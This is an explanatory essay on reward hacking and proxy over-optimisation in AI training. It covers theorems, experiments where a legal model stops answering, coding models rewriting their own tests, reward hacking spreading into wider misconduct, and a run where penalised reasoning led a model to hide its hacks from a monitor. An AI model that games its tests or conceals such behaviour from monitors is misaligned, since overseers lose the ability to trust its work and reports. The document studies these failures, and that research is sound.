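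The theorem proves that bad models with a small penalty exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested two open reward models, which predict human ratings. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal. Tests on random strings of text were less clear for one of the two models, but gave no firm sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have required over 13 units of KL divergence for a gain of only about 0.02 points. But they did not search every possible string, and a light-tailed score doesn't show that errors are independent of quality. They think dependence between the two probably explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues saw in models of this kind.

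A different penalty can close this loophole. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare output more heavily. Rényi divergence of order 2 is log Σ P(x)²/Q(x). In the power-law example, it is about 11.5 for the first change and 18.4 for the second, so aiming for a higher score now brings a larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, capping this divergence limits how far the average score can rise. The theorem doesn't ensure that the proxy tracks the goal, but in their experiments the proxy agreed better with a more trusted score than it did under a KL penalty.

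### Proxies that leave something out

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact definition of a proxy that can never mislead a developer. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) such that the proxy ranks the first above the second and the goal ranks the second above the first. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the goal.

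The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable, because the one point lost by leaving the kitchen dirty can't outweigh a gain of at least one point in the other two rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner.

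The safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Policy A cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. Policy B cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The two-room proxy gives A 0.5 and B 0.4, but the owner values A at 0.5 and B at 1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives all policies the same value. But for a finite list of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the goal.

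Language models choose their words at random, so the negative result applies to them. But a proxy counts as hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never go near either of them. Hackability is therefore, as Skalse and colleagues write, "far from a guarantee of hacking". In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use a more practical test. They start with a proxy that correlates with the goal under some reference policy, such as the starting model, and call it hackable only if fully optimising it achieves less of the goal than the reference policy does.

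*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), whose model Neth used, proves that fully optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm under certain conditions. The proxy must be fixed, rise with the features it includes and omit at least one that people value. Moving the world far enough in any direction must also make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is closed and bounded.) Full optimisation then eventually pushes the true value down to u or below, for any u however low, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. Conversely, if the closed-and-bounded condition fails, some incomplete proxy avoids this outcome.

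Their example is a content feed whose value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a value of 20. If no amount can fall below zero, a feed that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each, no diversity and no well-being, for a value of 14.1. The full theorem allows much worse results because the omitted features can fall further. Like Neth's version, it does not specify when more optimisation starts to do harm.

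### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses how much a developer would have to specify if every omission is dangerous. It considers objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the AI system brought them about. In their model, the danger comes from the system's competence. A robot with random controls falls over, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, and almost any such rearrangement is terrible for people.

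Let v be the lowest acceptable performance, and w roughly the performance that results from expertly pursuing an arbitrary objective. Let p be the chance that a very capable system could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance. Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe fixed proxy must contain at least

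(1/p) × [v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

bits of information about what the designer wants, with logarithms to base 2. The bracket grows with the difficulty of identifying one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because most outcomes turn out to be unreachable, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. No designer could supply that much. But the bound is very sensitive to quantities nobody has measured. With v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small for AI training data. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte, w would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

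Perhaps it is, since almost every conceivable sequence of future events is gibberish. A person can rule out gibberish with one short rule, but the theorem doesn't allow for that because it assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but still treats each cluster as unrelated to the rest. Human preferences have far more structure. For example, learning that people dislike blackouts tells you something about an enormous number of possible futures.

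Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the system's capability with a KL penalty that keeps it close to uninformed behaviour. Under this limit, some proxy and some positive level of optimisation pressure give better results than uninformed behaviour, however few bits the designer can supply. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out to be better than others. The theorem does not establish the size of the improvement or provide a way to find the right pressure. The result is consistent with the power-law example, in which keeping the top 10% gave excellent results but keeping the top 0.1% did not.

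### Should developers stop early, or revise the proxy?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from results like these that developers need a "principled limit" on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that training never fully achieves its stated objective, and that the stated objective never fully captures what the developer wants. The gap can grow in any of the many ways the proxy leaves unconstrained, so it probably has a heavier tail than the goal, which makes strong Goodhart a "plausible default". Nobody can locate the turning point beforehand, and a capable system may be resisting correction by the time the turning point becomes visible. Developers could limit optimisation by stopping training early or using a smaller model.

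The weakest step is the claim about tails. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and they say that the tail of the error is unknowable. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could know that it is heavier than the goal's. Researchers can measure the tail of the score instead. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of that tail separately for each question put to a language model, and selects answers less aggressively when the shape looks dangerous. This beat fixed selection rules on tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference. But a score can be heavy-tailed because a few answers are hugely overrated or because a few are superb, and researchers can tell which only by measuring the goal in some way.

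Developers could also cap the score, which removes its upper tail. Kwa and colleagues point out that capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses, which matter a great deal in finance.

A more important objection is that developers revise their proxies. If a support system starts closing tickets on slow customers, the company can stop counting those tickets. The theorems about omitted features and information both assume a fixed proxy, and the researchers who proved them propose revising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that revision can work. In their method, a person regularly looks at the current state and gives the system a new proxy made up of the features where a small improvement adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the content feed, those are always the features the system has neglected most. Each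 round raises the true value, until the features outside the proxy matter as much at the margin as those in it. If the system also leaves the features outside the current proxy untouched, and the proxy pairs the features that matter most with those that matter least, the process converges on the best possible state.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a related guarantee that, under its assumptions, fully optimising the repaired proxy does no worse than the reference policy.

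The theorems seem to me to be a case against leaving a proxy unrevised. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee has demanding conditions. The person must be able to see the true state and know which features matter most in it. The system must not waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the revision. A company can meet these conditions fairly well for closed tickets, where mistakes show up within days, but it would struggle to meet them for a decision that loses customers two years later. Marklund and colleagues add that a designer can usually patch any one failure after seeing it, but can't list all the possible failures in advance. Patching is therefore enough only if the first instance of each failure is survivable.

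Maier and colleagues' proposal therefore makes most sense where a mistake would be irreversible or take years to discover. In other cases, a developer who can measure the goal, even on a small sample, can keep optimising until the measured result stops improving. Setting a limit in advance would mean guessing the turning point, which Maier and colleagues say nobody can locate.

### Is there a hard limit?

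Proving a hard limit on self-improving AI would require showing that optimising any proxy available to it eventually stops advancing the goal, whatever the system does. No theorem here shows that. Kwa et al. and Skalse et al. prove that bad policies exist, while the results on eventual failure apply to fixed proxies under particular conditions. The theorems also don't establish the level of performance at which a proxy would stop helping, which could be far below that of a competent human manager or far above that of the best one.

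The closest thing to a hard limit is a simpler step in Marklund and colleagues' argument, which is that a proxy built from a designer's message can't contain more information about the designer's wishes than the message did. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that revise their own tests inside an isolated data centre. If they use only what is already there, their testing and revising amounts to one complicated fixed proxy, and more computing can't add information that the stored data lack.

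It can, however, get much more out of the information already present. The systems would start with a large part of what people have written, and nobody knows how much a sufficiently good learner could work out from that about how to run an organisation. The answer depends on what the data contain, which these theorems take as given.

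## What happens when language models are trained hard on a proxy

Researchers can prove that a proxy eventually stops helping, but to find where that happens for a given language model, they have to train it on the proxy reward and measure the goal separately. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of the pattern to look for.

### A rare reply that the reward overrates

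Suppose the support system can answer an angry customer in three ways. It can work through the problem, send a vague apology, or confidently promise a refund that the company often won't pay. With Gans's numbers attached to these replies, the starting point is:

| Reply | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works through the problem | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Vague apology | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
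| Confident promise | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant trait, such as a confident tone. The three replies score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on that trait. A developer who sampled replies from the starting model would find a correlation of 0.88 between reward and quality, and would have little reason to distrust the reward.

Now the developer trains the model to maximise its average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies each starting probability by exp(b × reward), where b = 1/λ, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger b, so b measures the optimisation pressure.

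| b | Chance of working through the problem | Chance of the confident promise | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.639 | 0.43 |

At first the pressure mostly removes vague apologies, because their reward is well below that of a good reply. The promise's reward is only 0.02 higher than the good reply's, and the promise starts out rare, so it takes much more pressure to become common. Quality peaks at about b = 29. Beyond about b = 121, the trained model is worse than the untrained one, although its average reward keeps rising. Most of the gain in reward comes early and reflects better replies, but quality falls by half as the reward rises by the last few hundredths.

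This is closest to an extremal failure, because the reward was a good guide to the replies the starting model usually gave but misleading for one it almost never gave.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a model in place of people

Plotting this curve for a real language model would have required an enormous number of human judgments, so in their 2022 experiment Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on human preferences, and they treated its scores as the ground truth. They used those scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold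 model.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the best. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

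Here α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly it goes wrong. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and all the improvement is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times that. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, so running the experiment up to n = 60,000 tested it as a prediction.

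If the small reward model's only errors had been random and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to extremal failure, and they interpret the lower β of larger reward models as a sign of greater robustness. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the reward model's size, so the main effect of a larger reward model was that the gold score peaked after more optimization and at a higher value.

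Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger language model did not exploit the reward more. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that more capable systems will exploit every proxy faster. However, the experiments covered only two sizes, and both models were weak by today's standards.

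The more serious limit is that the gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment measures how well a small reward model stands in for a bigger one, not how well either stands in for people. If both models score a confident tone above a correct answer, the curves count confidence as quality. People can also choose an answer that only looks right, and the experiment leaves out such mistakes. The curves therefore show one source of over-optimisation and probably understate the total.

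Direct alignment algorithms, which train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Lambert, in lecture slides on learning from human feedback, says the same pattern recurs in practice, with the training reward continuing to climb while other evaluations peak and then decline.

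### A legal model that stops answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, yes-or-no legal questions with known answers, which provided a real ground truth. They told the model to end each reply with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The proxy reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the amount of legal jargon (0.7) and the length of the reply (0.3), each measured relative to the starting model's usual output. The model's answer did not affect the reward.

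Over 476 training steps the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 questions that the model had not trained on, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
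| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The flat true reward hides most of this damage. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero. In the figures above, the true reward fell only from about 0.10 to 0.04, while the number of correct answers fell by 86%. Someone who tracked only the true reward would have concluded that training had achieved nothing, when it had ruined the model.

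This happened because the model could write at most 256 tokens (words or word-fragments) per reply, while the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits. Replies grew until they reached the limit, which cut off the answer because it came last. Sahoo and Shenk also prove that if a reply can contain just as much jargon without an answer as with one, never answering doesn't lower the proxy reward. They can't yet say whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or simply ran out of room, but a test with a higher limit would settle it. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, so it doesn't show that the model's legal ability survived.

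Two of their safeguards also failed. The first was a score designed to detect replies that sound like a lawyer but say little. It depended almost entirely on length, so it rose to its maximum along with the reward. The second, a check on citation format, passed all 12 case names they extracted from one set of the trained model's replies, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

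This is an extreme case by design. The reward had no connection to correctness, the starting model performed no better than chance overall, and Sahoo and Shenk ran the training once. The study is good evidence of how far a model will exploit surface features if nothing else is rewarded, but weak evidence about rewards that track quality reasonably well, as Gao and colleagues' did.

### Hacking in code, and what else the model learns

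Models can exploit a proxy even in programming, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. Tests check only the result, and very different programs can produce the same one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes shortcuts that pass the test without doing the work from a more drastic exploit, in which a model with access to the files rewrites the test itself. Rewriting the test is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, as is marking a ticket closed in the database. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning tends to make such exploits more frequent. Instructions given when the model is used reduce them but don't eliminate them.

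Cheating on tests can spread beyond the test environment. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then put it through reinforcement learning in coding environments that the company used for its real models. At about the point where the model's rate of successful cheating passed 2% of attempts, its behaviour began to worsen on all six of their tests for other misconduct. For comparison, they also trained in the same environments while discouraging the cheating.

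The reward scored only code, but training on it also damaged behaviour that it didn't score. Curves of proxy against goal leave out this wider damage. A developer who compared test results with the quality of the code would find some bad programs but miss the damage to other behaviour.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiments with open models, environments and software. A range of models consistently learned to hack in a range of settings. The spread to other misbehaviour was much less regular. Models misbehaved in extreme ways on some tests, but the rates were not consistent or high across all of them. It seems safe to conclude that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct, but too early to say how often it will.

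Removing every hack from the training data may not prevent hacking either, since *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that a model can learn to hack even when every label it trains on is correct. This is probably because the reasoning that accompanies an honest solution can still be preoccupied with the tests. In the examples analysed, 32% of the reasoning stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% identified a test as incorrect. A reader suggested another explanation, which is that discarding every hack leaves examples that come disproportionately from problems where hacking was difficult, and these may show a model considering hacking and then not doing it. In either case, a filter that checks only the final program doesn't remove these habits from the training data.

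Ordinary training can also teach a model to pay attention to the score in general. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, hints about what earned reward conflicted with direct instructions. The model increasingly followed the hints as reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities went on. A model with this habit doesn't have to find each exploit in a new task by chance.

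Much of the argument over why such traits grow has been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change those pressures rather than only penalize the trait.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers can evidently reduce the reward hacking that comes from training on proxies, and they seem to be getting better at it. But a fall in detected cheating shows that models cheat less only if the detection still works, and training can damage detection too.

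### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts. A model that is about to fake a result often writes that it will. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

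Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

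Together, the last two figures imply that if the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled while a monitor that searched for suspicious words reported a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. That is decent evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it, although the affected run was small and Google did not use it for any production model. The reasoning was informative as long as training did not reward or punish it. Once training did, the model could lower the penalty by changing what it wrote without changing what it did, which makes this a causal failure.

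A company that notices its support system writing "I'll close this before the customer replies" would do better to stop rewarding closed tickets and leave the sentence alone. Training the system not to write the sentence would repeat the same mistake, and a company could easily do this on purpose because it will want the sentence gone.

### What the remedies can and can't do

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is aimed at extremal failure. In the three-reply example it works well if λ is about 1/29, and Gans recommends a larger λ when developers are unsure of the reward. The penalty has been less effective in experiments. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the model had drifted. The penalty made training settle sooner, which a developer could also achieve by stopping early, and it widened the gap between proxy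 and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Sahoo and Shenk's model went wrong despite a drift penalty. In the open replication of the coding experiments, a penalty reduced the spread of misconduct, but the model still learned to hack, and its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A developer who relied on reading the reasoning might prefer the version without the penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that a penalty based on KL divergence may not constrain the model much if the reward's errors have heavy tails.

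Early stopping deals with the same failure more directly, but it works only when training on the proxy improves the model before harming it. If the reward has no link to the goal, the only good stopping point is before training begins. Early stopping could not have helped the legal model, which had no early improvement to keep. On one set of 84 questions, its accuracy was 50% after 15 steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the measured drift was still below 0.01.

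Averaging several reward models reduces regressional failure, but less so when their errors are correlated. For the company with 1,000 versions, averaging four scores with independent errors raised the winner's expected true value from 2.3 to 2.9. If the errors of any two scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scores raises it only to 2.5, and adding more scores can't raise it above about 2.65. Gao and colleagues suggest that real reward models may well be substantially correlated, which is plausible because developers often train them on similar data.

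Several reward models can also help with extremal failure if developers use the lowest score for each reply instead of the average. Suppose a second reward model gives the three replies 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The lowest scores are then 0.60, 0.48 and 0.40, so the confident promise comes last and more pressure always brings the model closer to the best reply. But this works only if the second model gives the promise a low score. If it was trained on ratings from the same people, and the confident tone impressed them, both models will score the promise too high.

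Correcting for a known fault takes fewer resources than training another reward model, but the results were disappointing in at least one important case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a correction for length, because long answers are a well-known way to get a higher score. The correction changed the trade-off between drift and quality, but it did not cure over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

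A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of specific questions, such as whether the reply identified the fault and whether the promised refund exists. It addresses proxies that leave something out, and causal failures, where the grader rewards something that merely accompanies quality. A rubric is only as good as its items and their weights, and the legal reward was in effect a rubric with three bad items. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists rubric grading among the evaluators that models learn to exploit.

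Sahoo and Shenk propose adding a reward for correct answers, and its effect would depend on its weight. Any reward, however small, would make a long reply that ended with a correct answer score higher than the same reply without it. But the original reward gave a bare "Answer: Yes" about −1.1 and the trained model's replies about 1.0, so correctness would need a weight of more than about 2 before a short correct answer could compete with a long evasive one. They also suggest simpler changes, such as asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length. They haven't tested any of these changes.

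Quantilization limits extremal failure by choosing at random among good options instead of concentrating on the very top ones. In the three-reply example, if the system picks at random from the top half of the starting model's replies, ranked by reward, the average quality is 0.88, slightly better than reweighting can achieve at any pressure. That half contains all of the confident promises, but they make up only 4% of it. With the top 10%, the average quality is 0.80, and below about the top 6% it is worse than with no selection. The top 2% consists entirely of confident promises. The method is attractive when bad outputs are rare to begin with, but it can't produce anything that the starting model wouldn't have produced, so it is a poor way to acquire new skills.

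Retraining the reward model on fresh judgments is the most promising way to counter extremal failure. Under Gao and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. With the amount of optimisation at which a single round's gold score would peak, ten rounds would improve the score 3.3 times as much as one round, and a hundred rounds 5.6 times as much. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

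In their calculation, the gold model can supply new labels on demand. Something similar is often possible for code, because developers can write harder tests and run them within minutes. A support department can phone a sample of customers the following week. But a firm that wants to know whether a reorganisation was wise has to wait years for one ambiguous result, and until then it can give the model only what earlier firms happened to record.

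## Records of work and writing about work as training data

Training a language model to predict computer code teaches it programming skills, because code is a record of programming. The same training on management books teaches it to write management books, because they are commentary on management rather than a record of it. Reed builds much of his argument on this difference. For most jobs, he writes, the training text contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps, so training on it is like training AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of chess games. He writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B." GitHub is a website where programmers keep and share code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a young company.

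Commentary used like this is proxy data. Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. He reports that Claude writes compellingly about the game but isn't great at playing it, because its training aimed at advice that looks good rather than strategies that win. He gives no match results, so this is more an illustration than evidence.

A complete record of work would contain what the worker could see, what the worker did, and what happened next. For a support case, this would be the customer's message and account, the reply and any refund, and whether the customer stayed. A book on calming angry customers contains none of this for any particular customer, but it may explain why a certain kind of reply works, which the records don't. Similarly, a list of chess moves doesn't explain the moves, and most people would learn faster if it came with a grandmaster's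 notes. Commentary is therefore useful, but for many jobs it is most of the data developers have.

### Documents that are part record, part commentary

Most office documents fall somewhere between a program and a management book:

| Document | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Email refusing a refund | The refusal, word for word | Whether the customer left |
| Minutes of a meeting | The decision | Most of the argument, and anything people settled beforehand |
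| Court filing | The lawyer's finished argument | Drafts, abandoned arguments and the other side's view |
| Finished financial model | Assumptions and formulas | The steps of building it, and whether the forecast came true |

Whether a document counts as a record of work depends on the skill being learned. A court filing is an excellent record of legal drafting because it is what the lawyer was trying to produce. But it is one-sided commentary for someone who wants to learn how to avoid the lawsuit.

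Reed's distinction between code and almost everything else therefore seems too sharp. An email that approves a budget is the approval, just as a saved change to a program is the change, and much of management consists of such messages. Code is also an incomplete record, since a finished program doesn't contain the versions its author tried and deleted. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) describes a market in which buyers also want the history around the code, including reviews, tickets and design documents.

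*报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报, gives an example of how such pieces fit together. A ticket describes an employee's problem logging in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, a workplace chat program. The solution is in an email, and the code change is on GitHub. Together, these are nearly a complete record, but the job is small and has an obvious result. A reorganisation might leave thousands of messages over several years but no record of the conversations people had in person, and no final message would establish that it had worked.

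### Never recorded, kept private, or not yet in existence

Reed claims that for most tasks of interest the required data "does not exist at all", then adds "at least not in a form that companies can readily feed" to their models. Data that doesn't exist and data that is hard to feed to a model are different problems, and spending money solves one better than the other.

Some skill is tacit knowledge that has never been recorded. An experienced support manager, for example, may sense from a customer's tone that the customer is about to cancel, without being able to state the rule. The obvious remedy is to start recording, as Tom Davidson proposes in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of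 experience of that job within four months.

Reed is doubtful. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he considers what would happen if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work. He suspects that developers would need months of such data to begin with, that the first round wouldn't work, and that learning to use the data would take longer still. According to the article, raw recordings of experts are also probably too unstructured for current training methods. Narration would help, but only with what the expert can put into words. The 300 years would also be made up of four-month pieces, which might teach an AI system a great deal about handling complaints but would not include anyone making a decision and living with it for five years.

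Other data exist but are private. Firms already hold millions of emails, tickets and prices, which a developer could buy if the firms agreed to share them. Reed's claim that the data don't exist is wrong for these records, although his narrower point about what AI companies can readily use may still hold.

The remaining data don't exist yet because the events haven't happened. No archive contains the ten-year results of a management method invented last month. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, where an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which ones work. Nobody can record or buy these results today. Someone has to try the method or medicine and wait, or predict the result from what is already known.

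Reed argues that a learner that needs a thousandth as much data is no better off if it has no relevant data. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument applies fully only to facts that nobody could infer from anything else. It applies to tacit skill only until somebody starts recording it, and to private data only until somebody buys the data.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

A developer can also lack data in a different respect, which concerns what new data would add to the data already in hand. Forethought credits the AI researcher Herbie Bradley with a division into three:

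- **Quantity** is the amount of data of a kind the developer already has.
- **Quality** is how well the people or systems in the data perform the skills that the data already show.
- **Coverage** is whether the data show a given skill at all.

Another million chat transcripts would increase the quantity of the support system's data, while transcripts from the ten best employees would improve its quality. If none of the transcripts show how staff persuade a busy engineer to look at a complaint, that coverage has to come from another source. Forethought gives the example of an expert building a financial model in Excel step by step, where the developer previously had only finished models.

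Tacit skill, private files and future events are mostly missing from the internet, and its size does little to make up for that. How large each gap is depends partly on what the learner can infer. A capable model could probably work out a sensible order for building the formulas in a finished spreadsheet, because they refer to one another. It would learn much less about negotiation from a signed contract, which doesn't list the offers that each side refused.

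### Why complete records of firms would still teach slowly

Even complete records of thousands of companies would give developers few results to learn from. According to Transformer, AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training. At a rough assumption of a thousand games a second, four hours would give 14.4 million results, each a definite win, draw or loss. Ten thousand firms run for five years would give 10,000 results, one per firm, so developers would need the records of 14.4 million firms to match AlphaZero's count.

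The comparison is a little unfair, because a firm produces other results along the way. Sixty months of revenue for each of the 10,000 firms gives 600,000 figures, but one month's revenue is usually close to the last month's, so these are worth far fewer than 600,000 independent results. They are also proxies. A company can improve this quarter's profit by cancelling maintenance it will need in three years.

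The results also arrive late. The five-year result of a decision made in 2026 comes in 2031, and by then competitors, customers and software may have changed so much that the lesson no longer applies. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change of regime.

Even when results arrive, they are hard to interpret. Suppose that reorganising a certain kind of firm raises its chance of surviving five years from 50% to 55%, which would be valuable to know. A researcher who could decide at random which firms reorganise would need about 1,600 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Answering this one yes-or-no question would therefore take 3,200 firms and five years, whereas a chess program playing a thousand games a second finishes 3,200 games in about three seconds.

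Real firms don't reorganise at random. Suppose that half of all firms are in trouble, and that 80% of the troubled firms reorganise but only 20% of the healthy ones do. Reorganising still raises every firm's chance of survival by five percentage points:

| | Survive after reorganising | Survive without reorganising |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy firms | 75% | 70% |
| Troubled firms | 35% | 30% |
| All firms | 43% | 62% |

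Someone who had only the bottom row would conclude that reorganising destroys companies, and data from more firms would make that wrong answer more precise. Correcting the error means comparing healthy firms with healthy firms and troubled firms with troubled firms, which requires knowing which were which at the time. Internal records are better for this than public statistics, because a finance director's worried emails may reveal trouble months before the accounts do.

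The count suggests that AlphaZero's method, in which a system tries nearly everything and keeps what wins, won't work for running real companies. An AI system might still learn to manage, since some human managers become very good after seeing only a handful of firms in a career.

### What AI companies build and buy

RL environments are AI companies' most direct attempt to fill these gaps. An environment provides a setting for tasks, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, and each task has a prompt and a grader. According to answers that Barber and Denain gathered from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a high-quality copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that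 Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments within a year.

Much of that money pays for human labour. At Mechanize, a company that makes programming tasks for AI labs, an engineer typically takes about a week to make one task. (Reed writes that each environment takes a week, but Mechanize bundles its tasks into environments.) Even if all of the firm's roughly 35 staff did nothing else, they would make fewer than 2,000 tasks a year. AI already does part of the work, and its share may grow.

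The engineers spend most of their time checking, largely because graders go wrong. In one of Mechanize's examples, the prompt told the model to push its finished work to the main branch, the central version of the program. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed the work there. The grader checked only the original, so it gave a score of zero.

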